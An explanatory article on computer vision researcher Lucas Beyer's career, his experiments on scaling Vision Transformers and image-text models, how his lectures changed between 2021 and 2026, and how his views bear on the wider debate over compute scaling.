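# Lucas Beyer's views on scaling, compute and the pace of AI progress

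## Who Lucas Beyer is and what the scaling debate is about

Lucas Beyer is a computer vision researcher in Zurich who has spent much of his career measuring how image models change as they grow and train on more pictures. He co-wrote the paper that introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image model based on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. ViT cuts a picture into patches and processes them the way other transformers process words. Beyer has worked at Google, OpenAI and Meta, and he posts on X as @giffmana.

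AI developers have relied heavily on scaling, which means training with more parameters, data or compute in the expectation of a better model. Researchers disagree about how long scaling will keep improving models. Beyer has run scaling experiments and joined the public debate. His position is hard to determine, partly because "scaling works" can mean several different things, and partly because much of what appears under his name is either joint work or a joke.

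### Career

Beyer grew up in Belgium and studied computational engineering at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. He started a PhD there on software for quantum-physics simulations but gave it up after about six months because the physics wasn't fun, he explains on his homepage. He then began another in computer vision, on how robots can perceive people, and finished it in 2018. In July of that year he joined Google Brain (now part of Google DeepMind) in Zurich, according to his CV, last updated in July 2024.

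At Google he first worked on pre-training and network designs for image models. From about 2021 he co-led research on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, in his case mainly images and text. His colleagues Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai are both co-authors on fifteen of the nineteen papers he selected for his CV, including Big Transfer (2020), a study of large-scale pre-training for image models; the ViT paper; and PaliGemma (2024), a three-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text as input.

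OpenAI hired all three in December 2024 to work on multimodal AI at a new Zurich office, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*. Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich* named them as the office's leaders, based on an internal OpenAI memo that Wired had published.

They stayed about half a year. On 25 June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hired all three for the company's "superintelligence" effort, and Reuters carried the story in *Meta hires three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports* (2025). Beyer confirmed the move on X the next day and denied that each of them had received $100 million. Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* (2025) traced that figure to a podcast in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had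 described Meta's offers. Beyer planned to stay in Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team*. His latest confirmed post, as of June 2025, is at Meta, though his announcement gave no title or project.

### What researchers scale

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. The model learns from training data, which consists of examples such as sentences or captioned photographs. During training, a computer runs these examples through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the output improves slightly each time.

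Compute is the total amount of arithmetic that training takes. Doubling a network's parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic per example, and doubling the number of examples doubles the total. Ten times the compute can therefore go toward a larger model, a longer training run or both, and dividing it badly between them wastes money.

Developers use compute at several stages. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest, in which the model learns from broad data. A language model does this by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Test-time compute is the compute a finished model uses to answer. A reasoning model uses far more of it than a model that answers straight away, because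 it works through intermediate steps first and may write pages of working for a single question.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. Researchers train a series of models from small to large, plot the errors and fit a curve through them. Often the curve is a power law:

error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the compute, a is a constant and b is the exponent. If b is 0.3, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.3), or about half. With b at 0.1, the same increase removes only about a fifth of the error, and halving the error takes 1,024 times the compute.

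Many real curves also have a floor, an error that no amount of compute removes. Some photographs are ambiguous, some labels are wrong, and nobody can predict every next word. The formula then becomes error = floor + a × C^(−b). The table gives invented figures for a model that starts at 20% error, with b set to 0.3 in both columns.

| Training compute | Error with no floor | Error with a floor of 8% |
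|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 20% |
| 10× | 10% | 14% |
| 100× | 5% | 11% |
| 1,000× | 2.5% | 9.5% |

The errors in the right-hand column flatten out, which researchers call saturation, even though the formula holds perfectly in every row. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about scaling. The last tenfold increase reduced the error by one and a half percentage points, so one of them can fairly complain that scaling is no longer worthwhile. The other can just as fairly reply that scaling works exactly as predicted, because every point fits the curve.

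### Three questions inside "does scaling work?"

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the long scaling-up of training compute had ended. In the discussion that followed, he separated three questions that people in the wider debate also tend to confuse: whether the fitted curve still holds, how fast training compute is growing, and how much practical value each tenfold increase brings.

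Whether the curve holds is a narrow technical question because, for language models, it shows only the error in predicting unseen text from the same sources as the training text. Ord is sceptical about scaling, but he thinks the scaling laws may well still hold and would not be surprised if the curve had no kink.

Growth in compute depends on money, chips and electricity. In early 2026, Ord estimated that the yearly increase for leading models had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's leading model used only about twice the training compute of the original GPT-4, which was by then almost three years old. Under the invented law above, leaving the floor aside, the error halves every year if compute grows tenfold a year. If compute grows threefold a year, halving the error takes a little over two years under the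 same law.

Practical value is the hardest of these to measure, because people don't buy models for their next-word error. Ord's main example is GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. He says the company was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it. He suspects that developers had already trained on all the books, so the extra text was marginal material like Reddit comments. A rival explanation is that the model cost too much to run for customers. Ord accepts this and counts it as one reason pre-training stalled. That seems fair as a point about practical value, but high running costs are not evidence against the curve.

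Ord also counts only the gains from adding more chips as scaling. If a better training method produces a better model from the same compute, he credits the researchers who found it. By this definition, AI can advance quickly while scaling contributes little, so someone can be impressed by the pace of progress without taking a side on scaling.

Post-training and test-time compute complicate the debate, because developers can scale those too. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that most of its benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer chains of thought. If so, much of the cost shifts from training, a one-time expense, to generating each answer. But he also estimated, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that developers could raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training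 compute, and about tenfold again after that.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes how Ord counts test-time spending. Longer tasks take more compute, so Redwood measures the AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. Suppose a model does a $100 job for $1, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $10. Spending per task has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 1% as much as a human. On Redwood's definition, the successor's improvement does not come from scaling up test-time compute.

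A remark like "scaling isn't over" could therefore mean that models will keep improving with more compute, that developers will keep adding compute, or that products will keep getting better, and it could refer to any of several kinds of compute. Beyer's own experiments mainly concern the first claim, as it applies to image models. They cannot establish how fast language-model developers will add compute or what customers will gain from it.

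### How far to trust each kind of record

Beyer's papers are the firmest evidence about scaling, but they show less about his own views because he wrote them with others. The ViT paper has twelve authors, and in his CV he marks six of them, himself included, as equal contributors. PaliGemma has thirty-five authors. All co-authors put their names to a paper's conclusions, but any of them may have written a given sentence, and they can agree on a result yet disagree about what it implies for the next five years. Attribution is easier for papers with fewer authors, such as *Scaling Vision Transformers*, a 2022 follow-up to the ViT paper. It has four authors, and Beyer is one of three marked as equal contributors.

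His homepage gives a little evidence of his own views, because he sums up his favourite papers there in a line each. He writes that "ViTs scale very well" in his summary of *Scaling Vision Transformers*, and his advice for Big Transfer is to scale the model, the dataset and the length of training together. These summaries are in his own words, but they promote joint work and none of them is a forecast. Readers also have to watch for jokes, since he calls himself "the greatest person earth has ever seen" in a paragraph he evidently wrote for chatbots to pick up.

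Lectures are better evidence of his own views because he prepares and delivers them alone. His CV lists half a dozen summer-school and university lectures and more than twenty invited talks up to 2024, many with recordings. A recording shows what he said and when, but not always what he believes, since a lecturer simplifies for beginners and explains the field's common view alongside his own.

Beyer's posts are the most direct record of his views and the easiest to misread. The clearest are plain statements about himself, like the one about his move to Meta, which ITC.ua's *Where is 100 million* printed in full: "yes, we will be joining Meta", and "no, we did not get 100M sign-on". Even there, he denies only the $100M figure and doesn't give the real one.

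Beyer rarely states his opinions on scaling so clearly. Many of his posts are jokes or one-line replies that make little sense without the post above them. His reposts are even harder to interpret because someone else wrote them. On Bluesky, for example, he reposted a message about o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, in which the writer mocks people who say that "scale is done". Beyer may have agreed with the message, found it funny, or just wanted to pass on the news. A post is good evidence of his view only if he states the view himself, means it seriously, and there is enough context to tell which question about scaling he is answering.

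His employer at the time matters too. OpenAI had just hired him when it previewed o3, for example. A researcher at a company that builds very large models has some reason to speak well of them, and confidentiality will usually stop him from citing the unpublished results that would best support or undercut his opinion. As a rough guide, he was at Google until late 2024 and at OpenAI until June 2025, and then went to Meta.

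## What his published experiments found about scaling

Beyer's scaling experiments date from his years at Google. The results in the first papers strongly support scaling. The later papers are mostly about what else improves a model when the budget stays the same.

### The Vision Transformer

In 2020 the best image models were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Their design builds in useful assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues removed nearly all of these assumptions to see whether a model could learn what it needed from data.

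ViT cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector called a token, which is used as a word would be in a language model. The model adds another learned vector for the patch's position and puts one extra token at the front of the sequence. In the layers that follow, every token can draw on every other token, and a classifier then predicts the picture's class from the extra token.

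How well ViTs worked depended on the amount of training data. After pre-training on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, ViTs did worse than convolutional networks, and the Large ViT did worse than the smaller Base version. On ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images, Large and Base performed about equally well. The larger ViTs showed their full advantage only on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images. When the team trained on random subsets of JFT, a Base ViT did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more.

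"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" reports that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into a model. In a controlled comparison, Vision Transformers needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy had not levelled off at the largest size tested, 632 million parameters, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues expected further scaling to help.

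### A formula for the curve

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) extended the range until the curve did bend. The models ranged from five million to two billion parameters, and the datasets from one million to three billion images. Compute ranged from less than one TPUv3 core-day to more than 10,000. A core-day is one core of a Google AI chip running for a day.

They tested each model in two ways. In fine-tuning, they continued training the whole network on ImageNet. In the ten-shot test they froze the network and fitted a simple classifier on top, using ten labelled pictures per class. They then fitted a curve through the best results at each level of compute:

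E = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

E is the share of pictures the model gets wrong, and C is the compute in core-days. This is again the power law with a floor. The constant a sets how much error compute can remove, b sets how fast that error shrinks, and c is the floor, which flattens the curve at high compute. The new constant, d, flattens the curve at low compute, where the smallest models did better than a plain power law predicts because even a trivial guess is sometimes right.

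The conference version of *Scaling Vision Transformers* gives the fitted values. The formula for fine-tuning is E = 0.09 + 0.26 × (C + 0.01)^(−0.35). At 100 core-days, the power term is about 0.20. Multiplying it by 0.26 gives 0.052, and adding the 0.09 floor gives an error of 14.2%. The ten-shot formula is E = 0.12 + 0.63 × (C + 0.52)^(−0.32). The table applies both formulas, and its last row extrapolates well beyond the experiments.

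| Compute (core-days) | Error after fine-tuning | Ten-shot error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 13.6% |

The first tenfold increase in compute reduces fine-tuning error by 14 percentage points, while the step from 1,000 to 10,000 core-days reduces it by a little over one.

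The largest model, ViT-G, was close to the curve. It reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record at the time, and 84.86% in the ten-shot test. With one labelled picture per class, it reached 69.52%. Size only partly explains the few-shot results, because the team had also found that penalising large weights in the network's final layer much more heavily improved few-shot accuracy, though it made the model worse at its pre-training task.

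Zhai and colleagues took the floor as support for the idea that ImageNet itself has a performance ceiling. They had some evidence for this, since ViT-G beat the largest earlier ViT by only 90.81% to 90.72% on a corrected set of ImageNet labels that Beyer had helped to produce. But the floor also depends on the training, so it is better read as the limit of one training recipe than as the limit of the task. When they pre-trained on ImageNet-21k instead, the fitted floor for the same ten-shot test was 24% rather than 12%. CoCa, a later model of similar size with a different training method, reached 91.0% on ImageNet, an error of 9.0% that the fine-tuning formula allows only with unlimited compute.

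The formula is no safer at the other end. At zero compute the fine-tuning version gives an error of 139%, which is impossible.

The curve also applies only when nothing else limits the model. A tiny ViT with 5.5 million parameters gained almost nothing from more data. Its best ten-shot accuracy was 51.6% with 30 million images and 52.1% with three billion. With the same increase in data, a Large ViT with 303 million parameters improved from 72.2% to 81.5%. Training the Large model for longer on the 30 million images eventually made it worse.

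Counting repeats, the Large model matched the tiny one after processing nearly 100 times fewer images in the ten-shot test and about 20 times fewer with fine-tuning. This didn't always save compute, because the Large model does about 49 times as much arithmetic per image. By that measure, it needed roughly half the tiny model's compute in the ten-shot test and about two and a half times as much with fine-tuning.

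Beyer's one-line summary that ViTs scale very well is fair for the range the team measured, but the paper cautions that its conclusions may not hold at larger scales or for other kinds of model.

### Why the curve does not settle anything about language models

These constants come from models trained to sort pictures into about 30,000 labelled categories, whereas scaling laws for language models describe error in predicting the next word. An image classifier's error on a fixed test can flatten because the test has bad labels or is nearly solved, so we can't infer from that plateau where next-word error flattens.

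ViT-G, with two billion parameters, was also far smaller than GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the year before, which had 175 billion. None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning or long chains of reasoning, so they can't show whether compute used for them improves results.

Zhai and colleagues noted that studies of language models and machine translation had also found that larger models need fewer examples. This makes it more plausible that transformers scale in broadly similar ways across domains, but it doesn't give the exponent or floor of a chatbot's scaling curve.

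### Getting more from the same budget

In June 2021, the same month as the scaling paper, Beyer and several of the same colleagues showed that a better training procedure could replace a good deal of data. *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared 28 combinations of augmentation and regularisation across many models. Augmentation distorts or blends the training pictures so that the model rarely sees the same one twice. Regularisation makes memorising harder, for instance by randomly switching off parts of the network.

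"How to train your ViT?", which Beyer co-authored, found that combining more compute with the right data augmentation and regularization could improve a model about as much as training it on ten times more data. Models trained this way on ImageNet matched models trained on ImageNet-21k without the added augmentation and regularization. A Base ViT trained this way on ImageNet-21k reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.2% for the original version trained on JFT-300M, which has more than twenty times as many images as ImageNet-21k.

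When the team made only 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, almost every form of augmentation or regularisation hurt all but the largest models. With 300 passes, it helped more of them. Developers without a private collection of 300 million images can therefore use these techniques to make up for having less data, but only by using more compute. At equal compute, models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k adapted better to a set of 19 varied tasks than models pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet, and Steiner and colleagues still recommended using more data when the compute budget is fixed.

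Two years later, *Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin et al., 2023), which Beyer wrote with three colleagues, found that the earlier large ViTs had been the wrong size for their compute budgets. From 115 training runs, they estimated how a network's depth (its number of layers), its width (the length of each token's vector) and the size of the hidden layer inside each block should grow with compute. The hidden layer should grow fastest and the width slowest. With ten times the compute, a model should have only about 2.5 times the parameters, and the rest of the added compute should go to longer training.

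They tested the recipe against ViT-g, a one-billion-parameter model from the 2021 study:

| | Shape-optimised ViT | ViT-g |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 428 million | 1,011 million |
| Training examples seen | 40 billion | 16 billion |
| ImageNet accuracy | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Arithmetic per image (billion operations) | 1,374 | 3,208 |

Both models used about the same compute to train, but the smaller one needs less than half as much to run. It did worse on some tasks. It scored 43.7 against the larger model's 44.8 on panoptic segmentation (labelling every pixel of a scene), and was about a point behind on a standard test of questions about pictures.

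The clearest change of position in Beyer's published work on scaling concerns model size. In 2021, he, Zhai and Kolesnikov concluded that, with enough data, it is better to train a larger model for fewer steps. In 2023, all three co-authored a paper that challenges "blindly scaling up vision models" and recommends training smaller networks for longer. Both papers conclude that a bigger compute budget calls for a bigger model, but they differ on how much bigger.

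Language-model research had just made a similar shift, with Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperforming the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. But the parallel is limited. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found that a language model's shape hardly affected its next-word error, although later work found that it did affect performance on practical tasks.

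### Larger batches stopped helping

Beyer's next experiments used pictures paired with text from the web instead of labelled pictures. The usual method is contrastive training, which OpenAI's CLIP made popular. One network turns each image into a vector, another does the same for each text, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The mismatched pairs come from the same batch, the group of examples the model processes before each update. A larger batch supplies more wrong captions to compare against, so researchers generally expected larger batches to help.

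*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), to which Beyer and Zhai contributed equally, introduced SigLIP, an alternative to CLIP's training method. CLIP is trained to pick out which caption in the whole batch belongs to an image, while SigLIP is trained to judge whether each possible pair matches, independently of the others. This takes less memory, and in one setup, where the image network was already trained and frozen, the researchers could raise the batch size from 512 to one million.

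Increasing the batch size to about 32,000 gave most of the benefit. In the frozen setup, accuracy rose slightly further and peaked at around 256,000. When they trained both networks from scratch, 32,000 was best and about 300,000 was worse. In multilingual training, average retrieval accuracy across 36 languages fell from 34.9% at 32,000 to 32.7% at 240,000. They had expected larger batches to help there, since a large batch contains more captions in the same language.

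The team kept the total number of examples fixed, so a larger batch meant fewer updates and no extra data. The batch-size result therefore doesn't show that scaling in the usual sense saturates. Given a long enough training run, a batch of 262,000 clearly beat one of 8,000. In practice, a developer who needs only 32,000 examples per batch can work with far fewer chips.

### What captions teach that matching misses

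Contrastive training has a weakness that larger batches don't easily fix. If a picture shows a dog chasing a cat, a model may be able to pick the right caption out of a batch using only the words "dog" and "cat", because the batch is unlikely to include "a cat chasing a dog". The model can then treat a caption as a bag of words, without encoding who is chasing whom. A model that has to write the caption can't use this shortcut, because it must predict the right words in the right order.

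*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar et al., 2023) compared the two methods on the same one billion image-text pairs, with closely matched model sizes and compute. Beyer is the last of its six authors and one of four credited with significant technical contributions. For 75% of the training examples, the best version of the captioner, CapPa, had to predict the whole caption at once without seeing any of its words. When a model can see the earlier words, it can guess many later ones from them and learns less from the picture.

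On a first test of word order and relations, the captioners easily beat the contrastive models. However, a captioner that never saw the pictures did almost as well, so much of the test measured knowledge of language. SugarCrepe, a newer benchmark, avoids this problem. On its questions about swapped objects or attributes, CapPa scored 83.1% and the matched contrastive model 63.2%. A much larger contrastive model reached only 68.6%, which suggests that a model's training task can matter more than its size.

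The two methods scaled similarly overall. On captioning and questions about images, CapPa improved somewhat faster with model size and with the number of examples. From the Base to the Large model, its lead grew from 1.6 points to 2.4 on one question-answering test but shrank from 5.7 to 4.3 on questions that require reading text in images. The evidence that captioning scales better is suggestive at most, because there were only four model sizes, the largest well under a billion parameters.

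Captioning was still weaker at zero-shot classification, in which a model picks the best class name for a picture without labelled examples, although the gap narrowed with scale. It is also slow at this task because it has to score every class name again for each picture.

The paper also helps explain captioning's poor reputation. OpenAI's original CLIP study had found that captioning scaled much worse than contrastive training, but that comparison used a convolutional network. Tschannen and colleagues found that captioning's disadvantage was largest with that architecture and much smaller with a ViT, which suggests that a method may seem not to scale just because it is paired with the wrong model.

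### SigLIP 2

By 2025 Beyer's former team was combining the methods. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) lists him among nine core contributors, for work he did before leaving Google. The model keeps SigLIP's pairwise matching and batch size of 32,000, and one of its four sizes uses the shape-optimised design. Training includes a captioning task from the start. In the last fifth of the run, the model also learns to predict a whole image's features from part of the image, and the features of hidden patches from the visible patches. The smallest models get a final round of training on examples that a stronger model helps to select.

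SigLIP 2 beat SigLIP at every size the team compared, with the same 40 billion training examples in the main run. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.7% to 79.1% for the Base model and from 80.5% to 82.5% for the Large model. SigLIP 2's extra training tasks use more compute per example, so some of the gain required more compute.

In SigLIP 2, a better training recipe improved the score about as much as making the model two and a half times larger. The new recipe raised the 400-million-parameter model's score by one percentage point, from 82.2% to 83.2%. Going from that size to one billion parameters within SigLIP 2 raised the score by about the same amount, from 83.4% to 84.5% at a slightly higher image resolution. Four years earlier, in 2021, the team had reached its record mainly by making everything larger.

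## How his lectures changed between 2021 and 2026

Beyer explained the thinking behind that 2021 record the same year in *Transformers in Vision*, a guest lecture for Stanford's CS25 course on transformers. The lecture is useful because he speaks for himself and because students' questions drew out opinions he openly called guesses. In May 2026 he lectured on vision again, to a robot-learning course at ETH Zurich.

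### What he told Stanford

Beyer said that he and his close collaborators were looking for a "general visual representation", and explained the idea with a guessing game. He showed the students five pictures from each of three classes of flower and asked which class a new picture belonged to. Then he did the same with satellite images, which most people rarely see. The last round used abstract scenes made of spheres and boxes, with three objects in every class A scene and five in every class B scene. People can solve all of these after a few examples, and a model with a general visual representation could too.

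He was working on vision because he hoped that by the time his one-year-old son grew up, there would be a robot, perhaps just an arm, that people who can't program could teach to do boring chores. He said good vision was only one of the things such a robot would need.

To measure progress, he and his colleagues had turned the game into the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). Anyone can enter a model trained on whatever data they like. They then adapt it to 19 tasks, with only a few examples of each class, and its score is the average across all the tasks. Some tasks use ordinary photographs, others use specialised images, and a few require counting or judging the distance to the nearest car.

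The self-supervised methods of the time, which learned from unlabelled pictures by, for instance, predicting a hidden part from the rest, did poorly on this test. Adding a few labelled examples to a large unlabelled collection raised the score a lot. Scaling up training on fully labelled pictures then beat everything the group had seen, which Beyer called "kind of a breakthrough". That last step changed the scale of training as well as the labels, so it doesn't show how self-supervision would have done with the same resources.

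Beyer's group got 300 million labelled images without labelling them by hand. Pictures on the web almost always come with some information around them, and a team at Google had built a system that automatically turned that information into labels, though with many mistakes.

The group's earlier work on convolutional networks had shown that, as with ViTs, more data helps little unless the model grows too. Increasing the training data to 300 million images improved a ResNet-50, the standard convolutional network, so little that even people inside Google had concluded the dataset wasn't very useful. A gigantic ResNet, which Beyer described as "slow as hell", kept improving as the data grew. Scaling the model and data together also made the models much better at recognising objects in odd places, such as a chair in a bathtub, an improvement nobody on the team had expected.

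The other ingredient was patience. Beyer showed a training curve that looked flat after eight GPU-weeks, the equivalent of eight graphics processors running for a week. A reasonable person would stop there, he said, "but we are not reasonable, so we keep going". After eight GPU-months, the same stretch of curve was clearly rising. When the group wound training down early, the model ended up much worse. A curve can therefore look saturated because the model is too small for its data or because the curve has not been followed for long enough.

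When a student asked whether a cleverer starting point could replace pre-training, Beyer said he didn't think so. He suspected that models work largely by matching new pictures to similar ones memorized in training, so a larger model trained on more data has more memory and more examples to compare with. He stressed that he knew of no evidence for this. It is the closest he came to explaining why scaling works. If he is right, scale helps most when new pictures resemble the training data.

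He also explained why he wanted models with "as little of our thinking built in" as possible. Experts had dismissed some moves by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as silly before they turned out to be strong, and he thought researchers' assumptions about vision might be just as limiting. He gave a small example from ViT. Nobody tells the model which patches are neighbours, but after training, the vectors that mark neighbouring positions resemble each other. He called his preference for fewer built-in assumptions a philosophy rather than the only right approach, and said that building them in makes sense for anyone who has little data and can't start from a pre-trained model.

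When a student asked whether the gains were levelling off, Beyer said no, because ViT was still improving with three billion images. His answer is compatible with the floor in the formula he and his colleagues published that year. He also predicted that the amount of available data would keep growing, and that what seemed massive in 2021 would be normal in five or ten years.

### The ETH lecture

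The points below from Beyer's 69-minute lecture *Vision in the Age of LLMs* (2026) rely on a one-paragraph, machine-generated summary because no transcript has been found. The summary is reliable enough to identify his topics, but not his exact claims or how he qualified them.

Beyer had used the same title at least twenty months earlier for a seminar at TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. According to his abstract in TII's *AI Seminar Series* (2024), he planned to discuss how language and large language models had changed vision, mainly through SigLIP and PaLI, his group's line of models that take both images and text. If time allowed, he would add cultural diversity and reinforcement learning for vision. Much of what he reportedly covered at ETH therefore goes back to his time at Google.

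At Stanford he described two stages, pre-training and "transfer" to a new task. By 2026 his recipe reportedly consisted of pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning. Each stage has a fairly standard role in vision-language models.

- **Pre-training** uses a huge number of pictures from the web together with the text that accompanies them. The model learns which words go with which things in a picture. This covers a great deal of ground but leaves gaps. The caption of a street photograph may name the city, for example, and ignore the writing on the shop signs.
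- **Mid-training** fills such gaps with a smaller and more selective mix of data that teaches particular skills, such as reading text in images.
- **Fine-tuning** uses examples in the form of the final task, such as a question about a picture and the right answer. It mostly teaches the model to apply what it has already learned.

It makes sense to leave skills like reading until after the main run, because small print needs higher-resolution pictures, which take a transformer much more compute. Beyer had explained why at Stanford. Every patch attends to every patch, so with the usual 196 patches each layer makes 196², or about 38,000, comparisons. Doubling the width and height gives 784 patches and about 615,000 comparisons, sixteen times as many. In his measurements this made little difference at ordinary picture sizes, but at 512 pixels ViTs slowed down much more than ResNets did.

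PaliGemma joins SigLIP's image network to Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. Beyer describes it on his homepage as a model "for transfer", meaning that users are expected to fine-tune it themselves.

Beyer also reportedly argued for training on image-text pairs. Most of the reasons for doing so appear in his earlier statements. Web pictures already come with text, so nobody has to label them. A sentence can also describe far more than a category can, including which object has which property, which researchers call binding. On his homepage, he claims that captioning "fixes all of contrastive pre-training's issues (like binding)". This claim goes further than the CapPa paper, in which captioning was still worse at zero-shot classification.

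According to the summary, he warned about regional bias in benchmarks such as MS COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs with captions and labeled objects. If most of a benchmark's pictures come from a few countries, discarding training data from everywhere else may raise a model's score while making the model worse for most of the world's people. Beyer had been making a related point for some time. He sums up *No Filter*, a paper he co-wrote, as advice not to filter image-text data, because filtering makes the model less culturally diverse. If he was right in 2021 that models rely on remembered similarity, this effect is to be expected, since a model can't remember images that weren't in its training data.

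### Which views changed

His advice about what to scale got broader. In 2021 he advised scaling the model, the data and the length of training. PaLI-X, a 2024 model listed among his publications on Google Research's *Lucas Beyer* page, also scaled up the variety of training tasks. Mid-training continues this shift because it changes what the model is trained on, not just how much it is trained.

He has consistently distrusted parameter counts as a measure of scale. At Stanford he said the number of parameters "doesn't mean that much", partly because a large share of a language model's parameters just store its vocabulary. He believed the largest language model was only four or five times bigger than the largest vision model when measured by arithmetic per example, and he attributed the gap to fewer people and resources going into vision. On his homepage he similarly advises reporting parameters,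 arithmetic and running time together, never just one of them.

In 2021 Beyer hoped for models with less human design, but that hope seems to have faded. He considered self-attention, the mechanism that lets image patches draw on each other, the most hand-designed part of the transformer. He showed the students MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces self-attention with simpler layers. Mixer did worse than ViT with little data but better with three billion images, which he called good news. Four years later SigLIP 2 still used a ViT. He may well still want less human design in models, but his best-known later work didn't go further in that direction.

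The change in supervision is smaller than it looks, because in both cases the information comes from people who were writing for other reasons. The labels of 2021 came from whatever surrounded a picture on the web. Image-text training uses the text itself, without first sorting it into a fixed list of categories, so the model can learn from everything the text contains.

Beyer was still harshly critical of self-supervised learning alone in early 2025, when his homepage, summarising an older paper, called it "kinda doomed" and too brittle. SigLIP 2, which came out at about the same time, adds two self-supervised tasks near the end of training but keeps text as the main source of supervision. This is consistent with his criticism, which applied only to self-supervised learning used alone. But in 2021 he had presented self-supervision as something his group tried and moved on from, so its return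 as a supplement is a change in practice.

He was already wary of benchmarks in 2021, but for a different reason, which was that a huge pre-training dataset can easily contain the images researchers later use for testing. In that case, he told the students, "you're just fooling yourself with good scores". His group used an internal Google tool to remove such duplicates, including rotated, squeezed or recoloured copies. They also found that many classic datasets had duplicates across their own training and test sets. On his homepage he traces this "obsession" to a small project on a head-pose dataset, where most test images had near-copies in the training set because both sets came from the same videos.

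Regional bias is harder to fix than duplication. Removing copies makes a score accurate for the photographs tested, but if those come from only a few countries, the score is still a poor guide to performance on photographs from elsewhere. VTAB has a similar limit, since its average score depends on which 19 tasks the researchers choose.

### Is perception solid enough to move on?

The biggest apparent change is in what Beyer thinks is left to do. At ETH, he reportedly said that perception is now solid enough for attention to shift to reasoning, planning and robot action. In 2021 he was working on perception. He also listed more mundane problems, such as models so large that people went back to smaller ones, and admitted that "nobody really knows what the models do".

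His interest in robots isn't new, though. He opened the Stanford lecture with a robot, and his doctorate was about how robots perceive people. The ETH lecture was also part of a course on robot learning, whose other talks covered manipulation and training robots from human data, so a speaker there would naturally end on action. But his estimate of how far vision has come may have changed.

"Solid enough" is a weaker claim than "solved". A researcher can think that models still make plenty of visual mistakes and that the next hour of work is better spent on planning. PaLI-X, from his own group, gives the weaker claim some support, since it set new records in 2024 on a range of captioning, question-answering and document tasks. But most of these tasks only require a text answer. To pick up a cup, a robot must locate the handle exactly, while a model can write a good caption without doing so.

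Models with high scores can also make basic mistakes. In the 2023 CapPa study, for example, contrastive models had trouble with swapped objects and attributes. That result isn't evidence against the models of 2026, but a claim about perception still needs tests that would catch mistakes like these.

The claim also depends on where perception ends and reasoning begins, which is unclear even in Beyer's own benchmark, VTAB. He said that its counting tasks need some more thinking, so a model that confuses three objects with five may have seen them badly or counted them badly. Perception looks nearly finished if counting and judging distance are classed as reasoning, but a good deal may be left if they are part of perception.

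In *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision*, Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group at MIT, rejects the division altogether. He expects vision, robot learning and control to merge into systems that learn to see and act together, and he thinks vision is too poorly defined for anyone ever to declare it solved. He shares Beyer's old dislike of hand-designed structure and also favors work on robots, but for a different reason. The view reported from ETH is that researchers can turn to action because perception is good enough, whereas Sitzmann thinks they won't find out what good enough means until the robot has to act.

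## What he has posted about scaling walls, reasoning models and the pace of progress

Beyer's clearest public argument about compute is *The Speed of VITs and CNNs* (2025), a blog article on image models. He has no known post or article responding to the 2024 reports that scaling had hit a wall, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remarks on pre-training that year, the reasoning models o1 (from OpenAI) and R1 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek), or Apple's 2025 paper on the limits of such models. Nor is he known to have written about forecasts of AI progress or who has enough compute to do research. He may well have commented on any of these topics, since he posts a lot and old posts on X are hard to find. Some of his earlier work and remarks are still relevant to them.

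### Are Vision Transformers too slow?

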